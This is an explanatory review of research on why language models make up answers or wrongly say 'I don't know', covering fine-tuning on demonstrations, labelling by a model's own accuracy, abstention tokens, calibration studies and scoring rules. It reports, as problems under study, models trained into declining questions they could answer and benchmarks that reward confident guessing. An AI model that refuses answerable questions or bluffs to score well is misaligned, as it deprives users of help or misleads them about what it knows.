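Experiments on predicting a model's behaviour in general, not just whether its answers are correct, also give mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps observers predict what it will do in other cases. In every family of models, the model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. Models that reason at length had seen their own reasoning, which may explain part of the advantage, but the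 family that doesn't reason this way had an advantage too.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way. When they worked from an abstract description, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. This rose to 0.19 when they received measurements of their past behaviour. An outside model given the same measurements reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record and available to anyone who read it. Models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's.

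These results don't rule out a usable "I don't know". A person who asks for a date benefits from a correct warning, even if another model could have given the same warning from the question alone. But a warning based only on the question has the same limitation as doubt copied from human writers, because it reflects how hard the question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. Counting a model's correct answers over repeated attempts avoids this limitation, and an observer can count them as easily as the model can.

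## How fine-tuning on human-written answers teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture that fine-tuning a model on example answers teaches it to make things up when those answers contain facts it doesn't know.

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported his two examples. In one demonstration, the question is what genre *Star Wars* belongs to, and the answer is "sci-fi". The model already learned this fact in pretraining, so copying the answer teaches it to recall such facts. In the other, the question is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the answer is *Solo*. If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model has nothing to recall. It can still reduce its training penalty by giving more probability to plausible film titles, so it learns to produce one when it hasn't learned the right one.

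An annotator's "I don't know" can be just as misleading. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, imagine an annotator who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden as US president and says so in a demonstration. If the model does know, the example trains it to withhold the answer.

Annotators can't avoid these errors by being more honest or more careful. Both *Solo* and "I don't know" are true when the annotator writes them. Whether they are good examples depends on what the model knows, which the annotator can't see.

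Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument as a dilemma. A model that copies *Solo* without knowing the film may memorize that one answer, which does no harm but helps with only one question. Or it may learn a habit that carries over to other questions, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, but the habit here is making up answers.

Goldberg applies this only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. He excludes summaries, because the prompt contains everything the model needs, and stories, because invention is welcome there. He and Schulman both recommend reinforcement learning for factual questions, because made-up answers will usually score badly.

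### Answers to unfamiliar questions

The most direct test comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They suggest that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar questions learns a single "blind guess" for all of them:

*P*ᵤₙf = the *P* that minimizes Σᵢ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the example answer to question *i*, and *L* is the training penalty. *P* gives each possible answer a probability that doesn't depend on the question. With the usual penalty, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples, just as a base model learns to say "I don't know" as often as writers do.

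Kang and colleagues tested this on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, only the familiar questions had this even spread, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving each letter a probability of 25%, while the model trained on the second moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

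The training data had no labels showing which questions were unfamiliar. The model must therefore have had some internal signal of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning linked that signal to a particular way of answering.

The researchers then used trivia questions to test admissions of ignorance. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by drawing 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on different labels:

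| Labels in the training set | Replies as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often the model said "I don't know" |

The random labels resemble those of an annotator whose gaps in knowledge have nothing to do with the model's. The model learned from them how often to say "I don't know", but not when to say it. Labels from real annotators would probably work somewhat better, because many obscure facts are unknown to both the annotators and the model.

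Mistral 7B, another open model, behaved similarly. But Kang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for a single task, whereas a general assistant learns from many kinds of examples. They also used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results might differ when training changes the whole model.

### Copying another model's answers

Developers often fine-tune a small model on a larger model's answers, which costs less than hiring annotators. Schulman predicted that this would make the small model hallucinate more, and mentioned Alpaca as an early example. Goldberg adds that the small model may also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the larger model couldn't, because it copies the larger model's admissions of ignorance along with its answers.

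Wee and Baghdadi tested this with two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers kept the correct answers as labels and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", so each set of labels matched what one of the models knew. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on either set and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes through the training data. These are the averages over the five tests:

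| Labels from | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

The small model gave more than twice as many wrong answers with the larger model's labels as with its own. But correct and wrong answers both increased by 787, so the small model's own labels had made it too cautious on some questions. Whether the larger model's labels are worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

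The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of inheriting a boundary. The larger model got more questions right, so fewer of its labels were "I don't know", and the small model may simply have learned to say it less often. The experiment with random labels is more convincing on this point because it kept the number of "I don't know" labels the same. Wee and Baghdadi also didn't test whether a model inherits false admissions of ignorance. Future work could test this by training the larger model on the smaller one's labels.

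A model that scores other models' answers can have the same problem. For reinforcement learning on biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues trained two such scoring models, both based on Llama 2. Each was meant to add 2 points for every true statement and subtract 3 for every false one. One of them, trained on texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, scored texts about unfamiliar subjects much too high. Kang and colleagues attribute this to training examples that earned high scores for facts the scoring model couldn't verify.

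The other scoring model learned from texts by Llama 2. When Llama 2 wrote about something it didn't know, it was usually wrong, so the scoring model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. Models trained with these scores made far fewer false statements than models trained with the first scoring model's scores, and about as many true ones.

People also post chatbot replies online, and these can end up in the pretraining text of later models. A chatbot's 2023 reply that it didn't know who won a certain election reflected a gap in its own training text. A newer model that copies the reply may deny knowing a result that its training text includes.

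Copying a chatbot's doubts may still do less harm than copying a person's. The comparison by Ashuach and colleagues suggests that different models tend to have similar gaps in their knowledge, so an older chatbot's "I don't know" is often true of a newer model too, unless the newer model has learned much more or the question concerns recent events.

The fine-tuning experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because they used thousands of examples in the same format, while pretraining mixes chatbot replies with a lot of human writing. A better test would pretrain two otherwise identical models and add an older model's replies to the training text of only one. If the replies cause underclaiming, that model should say "I don't know" more often than the other about facts that it has learned but the older model lacked.

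### Damage to facts the model already knew

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at answering questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization, and drew 170 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this measure. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

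The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The researchers continued for 50 passes, until it could reproduce every training answer. When half of the examples were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end.

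A simple formula fits the results of all the training runs fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *U* is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points, close to the fall the researchers observed.

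The damage was greater when all the training examples were unknown to the model. On the questions the base model had answered most reliably, accuracy was still 95.6% when training stopped early, but fell to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on facts it knew well scored 98.4% after 50 passes.

The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of organizations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's argument, because it suggests that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

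Another possible explanation is that the model forgot some of what it knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) begins by confirming the damage in three newer open models. In the smallest, a version of Qwen 2.5, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned thousands of new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

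To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew neither kind of place, so if it was learning to answer without grounds, both kinds should have lowered its accuracy on real places by similar amounts. Training on a million invented places with realistic names lowered that accuracy by 39 percentage points, while training on places with codes never lowered it by more than 4.

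The researchers also replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. With 10,000 invented places, the fully realistic names lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The loss shrank to 7.2 and then 3.8 points as they replaced more of each name, and to 2.1 points when the names were pure codes.

Their explanation is that a model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing what it has learned about one also affects the others. In a simplified model of memory, a training step that teaches "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score for "Milan is in Greece" by

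change = η × push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

where η is the size of the training step. A code overlaps very little with Milan, so learning that it is in Greece hardly affects what the model has learned about Milan. With enough realistic names, the score for Greece can overtake the score for Italy.

These results are good evidence that forgetting causes much of the damage, but they don't refute Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model can't answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model had known before fine-tuning. The model may have learned to name a country for any unfamiliar place, whether the place had a name or a code, and this test wouldn't have detected that.

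Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 2 by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca training set, the same method reduced the drop from 7.4 to 1.7 points. But protecting what a model knows doesn't teach it to say "I don't know" about the rest. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more knowledge rather than making them better at recognizing its limits.

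### Can the model simply learn the new facts?

A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that Schulman's argument assumes fine-tuning leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If training adjusts all the parameters, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*, and it then has grounds for its answer.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the facts in its training set. When Kaplan and colleagues trained all the parameters of the smallest model, it learned about 95% of the new facts. But users will mostly ask about other things. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model that had learned thousands of unknown facts answered only 3.2% of new unknown questions correctly. A model that learns the title of *Solo* also learns the habit of giving a title, which applies even to films it has never come across and whose titles it doesn't know.

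Fine-tuning may also end before the model has learned the facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes, and most of the new facts only later. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes a training procedure that used less than 2% of pretraining's computing power and data, which limited its ability to teach new capabilities. Stopping early prevents much of the forgetting, but by then the model may already have learned to give a definite answer to every question.

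Developers can instead remove examples whose answers the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that this avoided the damage without lowering accuracy, and they note that Meta also matched its fine-tuning examples to the model's existing knowledge when it trained Llama 3. But the model then has no examples of what to do when it doesn't know an answer. When the researchers kept those examples but changed their answers to "I don't know", the model answered 59% of new questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered every question. Because it answered fewer questions, its total number of correct answers fell by about a sixth.

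### Did demonstrations make InstructGPT invent less?

Another reader of Goldberg's post pointed to a paper Schulman co-wrote, whose results seem to contradict him. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, first on human-written demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. According to the reader, the paper shows that the version trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

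However, the paper counted invented details only in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the necessary information. A model that invents details there isn't making up for a missing fact, so this result doesn't test the argument. Another reader noted that the figure combines models of different sizes.

The paper's results on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test for common misconceptions, are more relevant. The table shows how the largest models did when the prompt included a few sample questions and answers but no instruction to be careful.

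| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning did best, as Schulman's argument predicts, but demonstrations also reduced the share of untrue answers, from 71.6% to 48.5%. Most of the improvement came from true but uninformative replies, which rose from 3.3% to 24.4%. Demonstrations apparently made the model more cautious, not more inclined to guess. This is only weak evidence about how a model handles facts it doesn't know, because the model can get a question about a misconception wrong by repeating a falsehood it has often read.

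The result counts against the claim that demonstrations always increase guessing. GPT-3 already gave many false answers before fine-tuning, so demonstrations that included some cautious replies could well have improved it. The result is compatible with the finding by Kang and colleagues that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. Demonstrations lead to guessing when they give definite answers to questions the model can't answer, and annotators can't tell which questions those are without testing the model.

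## Labelling questions by what the model itself gets right

A developer can test which questions a model can answer, then write examples that give a real answer to those questions and "I don't know" to the rest. Kang and colleagues labelled questions this way in their trivia experiment.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers, such as trivia questions.
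2. Have the model answer each question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
3. Grade the answers and work out the share that are correct.
4. Mark the question as known if this share reaches a chosen threshold, and as unknown if it doesn't.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions. The target is a correct answer for each known question and "I don't know" for each unknown one.

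Suppose a model answers five questions ten times each. The table shows the training targets at two thresholds.

| Question | Correct answers out of 10 | Target at a threshold of 50% | Target at a threshold of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Vänern in? | 10 | Sweden | Sweden |
| Who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate? | 9 | Max Born | "I don't know" |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | 6 | *Solo* | "I don't know" |
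| In which year did Huo Qubing march out from Longxi? | 2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| When is Zdan's birthday? | 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Raising the threshold flips the labels for Oppenheimer and Han Solo. The strict threshold trains the model to decline a question it gets right nine times out of ten, so the model underclaims if knowing means being right most of the time. The lenient threshold trains it to answer a question it gets wrong four times out of ten.

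Chance can also change a label. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time in the long run, it has only a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row, so the strict threshold labels the question unknown 40% of the time. Under the lenient threshold, this question would almost certainly be labelled known, but one that the model gets right half of the time could receive either label.

A developer can also skip the threshold and use the accuracy itself as the target. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the ideal confidence for a question as the model's average accuracy over all the answers it might give. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of ten should therefore state 80% confidence.

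### Early versions

The first experiments used models that are now far out of date, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, so their results are better evidence of how the method works than of what current assistants can do.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Copying human doubts would have failed because GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. The researchers measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question and used it as the confidence label for every question of that type. This rough method could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

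They trained the model on about 10,000 additions, subtractions and similar sums, then tested it on other kinds of questions. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model's gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 31 for a baseline that always stated the same confidence, chosen to fit the training questions. On multiplication and division, the baseline did better, with a gap of 8.5 points compared with the model's 19.

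In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model for one answer to each question and compared it with the reference answer. They always used the reference answer as the training target, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. One attempt is a poor basis for a label, because a model that guesses correctly 30% of the time will be trained to say it is sure of 30% of its guesses. This design also trains the model to produce answers it doesn't know, which can damage its existing knowledge.

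The added words nevertheless carried useful information. The researchers ranked answers by confidence and scored how well this ranking put correct answers first, with 100 as perfect. On exam questions from the subjects in the training set, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 69 with this training and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning. On simple factual questions, both methods scored about 94.

A variant of R-Tuning asks the model each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". It needs no reference answers to sort the questions, and it scored higher than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this variant labels the question "sure".

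*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2023) compared three ways of turning a model's ten attempts at each question into training examples. If the model gets a question right nine times, the question passes the first method's accuracy threshold, and the target is one of the model's correct answers. The second method adds the accuracy to that answer, as in "I'm about 90% confident". The third puts ten copies of the question into the training set, nine with the model's correct answers and one with "I don't know".

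With the third method, the model learns to say "I don't know" as often as it gets the question wrong, instead of as often as human writers admit ignorance.

Yang and colleagues also introduced two scores that treat overclaiming and underclaiming separately. The *prudence score* is the share of questions on which the model now admits ignorance, among those it didn't answer correctly either before or after training. The *over-conservativeness score* is the share of previously correct answers that the model has replaced with "I don't know". Their honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that declines every question scores 0.5 out of a possible 1, and so does one that never declines.

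Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used ten attempts per question and the strict threshold of 100%. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had hardly ever admitted ignorance. After training, it either answered correctly or rightly said that it didn't know on up to 79% of the test questions. This figure depends on the threshold, because "I don't know" counts as right even on a question the model had answered correctly nine times out of ten. Some labels were also wrong because the researchers graded answers by checking whether they contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.

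*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure. Meta took snippets of pretraining text and had the model write a question about each one. The model then answered the question several times without the snippet and graded its answers against the snippet. If the answers were informative but wrong every time, the model wrote a refusal, which became the training target. Because the questions come from pretraining text, this procedure finds facts that the model was trained on but didn't retain.

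### A special token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did without questions and labels. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary that means "I don't know", and continued pretraining on ordinary text with a changed target. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the new one. The size of this part is

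λ = ½ × (1 − *p*(correct token) / *p*(most probable token)).

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 30%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6), or 0.25, so training pushes the model towards 75% for "France" and 25% for the new token. If "France" is already the most probable token, λ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the new token.

Before the extra training, the open model Mistral 7B correctly completed 52% of trivia questions rephrased as unfinished sentences. After training on a billion tokens, it still got 52% of all the sentences right, but 72.5% of the answers it gave were correct, because it used the new token for many of the rest. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the share of its given answers that were correct rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%.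 Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small, which fits the trivia result but not the PopQA result.

The training also improved little on asking the model each question several times. When the researchers sampled several answers from the unchanged Mistral and accepted one only if more than half agreed in meaning, 68.5% of the accepted trivia answers were correct, and the model got 52.5% of all the questions right. The main advantage of the token is that the model needs only one attempt per question.

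The training also teaches the model to express doubt when it merely expected different wording. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the method only to selected tokens, such as names. Their two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, became unstable during training and lost much of their ability to predict text.

### Cleaner labels near the boundary

Aijaz and colleagues found that labels are least reliable for questions that a model only sometimes gets right. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that such questions teach a model contradictory lessons and that it is better to leave them out.

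The researchers first sorted 10,000 trivia questions by whether the model answered them correctly, and trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's internal activity. The classifier draws a boundary between the two groups, and a question's distance from the boundary measures how clearly it falls into one of them. For the questions closest to the boundary, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. They then applied the classifier to new questions, kept the quarter farthest from the boundary and fine-tuned the model on those, with "I don't know" as the target wherever the classifier predicted a wrong answer.

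The score, from 0 to 100, combines success at answering known questions and at declining unknown ones. On trivia, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 after training on the clearest quarter of the questions, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle and 73.2 with the quarter nearest the boundary. A version of R-Tuning without filtering scored 75.0. A simpler filter, which keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, reached 76.2. Removing unclear cases therefore helps a little, and the simpler filter achieves about half of the improvement without access to the model's internal activity.

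### Which training examples teach a model to abstain

Ordinary fine-tuning sets also contain examples that affect abstention, although nobody chose them for that purpose. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for them with *influence functions*. These estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example *z* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

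Here −∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the example pushes the model's parameters, and ∇*f* is the direction that makes abstention more likely. *H* describes how sharply the training penalty rises when the parameters move. An example scores high if it pushes the model towards abstaining.

In one example that scored as harmful, someone asks, "Is Aquaria's Luxaeterna and Shambala similar music or not something you know?" The answer in the training set compares their atmosphere and themes. In an example that scored as helpful, someone asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer says she is fictional.

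The researchers selected the most helpful or the most harmful 2.5% of the examples and retrained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The models abstained on more unanswerable questions when the answers were rewritten as abstentions, and on fewer when they were rewritten as definite answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

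A developer may therefore get further by correcting a few answers than by filtering the data. But Luo and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer, such as when AI will take over the world, so their result shows only that a few examples can change how readily a model abstains. It doesn't show that they can teach the model where its own knowledge ends.

### Labels for a model that no longer exists

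The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong outputs from each of three models after training. The original model had given the right answer in 9% of Mistral 7B's cases and 18.5% of the smallest model's. Labels marking these questions as known would have been out of date by the end of training. The sample contains only wrong outputs, so it doesn't show what share of its knowledge a model loses overall.

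Yang and colleagues also allow for questions that a model gets right only after training, either because it has learned something new or because it has become better at using what it already knew. If the target answer to such a question is still "I don't know", the model learns to withhold an answer it can now give.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by labelling the questions again after each round of training, but the model then has to attempt them many more times. The method with the special token avoids these extra attempts because it recalculates λ from the model's current predictions at every step. Reinforcement learning also uses fresh answers throughout training.

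Labels made for one model don't suit other models either, as Wee and Baghdadi found when they trained a small model on a larger one's labels. For a single model, the right label also depends on whether the model can look things up. For models that receive search results, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets the labels according to what the model can answer with the documents in its prompt.

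### Too many admissions of ignorance

Fine-tuned models often decline questions they could have answered, as Cheng and colleagues found after training Llama 2 on demonstrations. The strict threshold makes this more likely because it labels more questions "I don't know".

They reduced the problem with *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse reply. The pairs ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Demonstrations only show the model what to say, whereas these pairs also show it when "I don't know" is a mistake.

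Changing the mix of labels reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied how many had real answers as targets. As that number rose, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both errors at once.

The distance filter, which produced a better score on trivia, made the model too cautious in another test, where the prompt included a document that contained the answer. The original model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and the other 28.8% wrongly. After training on the clearest quarter of the examples, it gave only 9.2% wrong answers, but correct ones fell to 51.5%, so it lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. A model trained on the classifier's labels without the filter kept more of the correct answers, with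 67.3% correct and 13.0% wrong.

### New subjects

A model that has learned to admit ignorance about trivia may not do so in other fields. All the fine-tuning in the same research used trivia questions. For comparison, the research also includes models that were not fine-tuned, only instructed to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows the combined score for two models.

| Test questions | Llama 3 8B, instruction only | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, clearest quarter | Qwen3-8B, instruction only | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, clearest quarter |
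|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Search engine queries | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| School science | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Very hard facts | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

On trivia, R-Tuning raised the scores by 26 and 12 points. On the other questions, it added less than 2 points in four of the six cases and lowered the score in one. The exception is Llama 3 on school science, where the instruction had almost no effect. Training on clearer examples carried over somewhat better, but mainly in Llama 3.

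The original R-Tuning results were also mixed. On facts from new subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning 77 to 64 with LLaMA 13B but lost 75 to 78 with LLaMA 7B. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to refuse a "meta-skill" that generalizes to other tasks. Their models declined 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, far more than the other models did, but many of those questions contain a false premise or an invented concept, so they don't test whether a model can identify gaps in its own knowledge.

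### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for the poor transfer. They trained ten small open models, from Llama 2 to Qwen3.5-9B, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They tested each model on topics it hadn't trained on.

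They distinguished two properties of a model's answers. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its *consistency* measures how strongly it favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives a wrong option 97% and the other three 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 1%.

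The training used accuracy as the target and seemed to work. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation on new topics was 0.73. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because for the second the researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity rather than their words.

On new topics in medicine and the academic subjects, however, the trained confidence correlated more closely with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B in medicine, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option.

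Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The test used easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. By contrast, a medical model might train on surgery and face questions about ophthalmology.

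Further tests support this explanation. When the models trained on arithmetic answered medical or academic questions, their confidence again followed consistency. The researchers also measured how much each of 38,581 test questions resembled the training questions. The less a question resembled them, the closer the models' confidence was to their consistency rather than their accuracy.

Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical questions, confidence matched the models' accuracy almost perfectly, but only for questions in the training set. The models had apparently learned how well they did on those particular questions, not how to recognize their mistakes in general.

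The confidence still followed consistency when the researchers repeated the training with a readout halfway through the network, but its close match with accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared. They ran this test because their first readout was at the end of the network, where the output probabilities, and therefore consistency, are easy to obtain, and this could have explained the original result.

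### Errors the model repeats

When a competent model gets a question right, it usually answers it consistently. Consistency and accuracy differ most when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Labelling by repeated attempts correctly marks such a question as unknown, so the training set includes confident errors. But if the results of Yax and colleagues carry over to teaching a model to say "I don't know", the model learns to abstain on those questions and very similar ones, while remaining confident about its misconceptions in other fields.

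Suppose a model faces 100 questions from an unfamiliar field. It gives the same right answer every time to 60 of them and the same wrong answer every time to 15. Its answers to the other 25 vary, and on a single attempt it would get 10 of those right. If it answers all 100 questions, it gets 30 wrong. If it declines the 25 with varying answers, it gets 15 of the remaining 75 wrong, so its error rate falls from 30% to 20%. Requiring more consistency can't remove the remaining errors, because the model gives those wrong answers as consistently as the right ones.

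Filtering the labels may not help with confident errors. The classifier that An and colleagues use may place such an error far from the boundary, on the "known" side. Their method would then keep the question and train the model on a correct answer it doesn't know.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may be unable to detect such errors itself. Their evidence comes from small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem or looks up a source might find a contradiction that its first answer doesn't reveal.

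The consistency of a model's answers is still a better basis for "I don't know" than a writer's doubt, because it depends on what that model has learned. It can be used to warn the user when the model is guessing, as long as the guesses vary.

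## Rewards that make admitting ignorance pay

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. If the model makes up a birthday, it scores badly because the date is wrong, even if many forum users would have known the right one. The grader still needs the correct answer, but nobody has to find out beforehand which questions the model can answer. Whether the model learns to admit ignorance depends on how the score for "I don't know" compares with the scores for right and wrong answers.

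### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This is above 0, the score for "I don't know", when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0% for λ = 0, 50% for λ = 1 and 75% for λ = 3. The table shows the average score for answering three questions of different difficulty.

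| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should decline to classify something. Only the differences between the three scores matter, so a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer has the same 50% threshold as λ = 1.

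The rule describes what would earn the most points, but a model can't always follow it. If two questions look the same to the model, training pushes it towards whichever response scores better across both.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models count correct answers and treat everything else as a failure, which is the case λ = 0. Guessing a birthday at random then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while writing "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever a model believes about the correct answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

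"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this research. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

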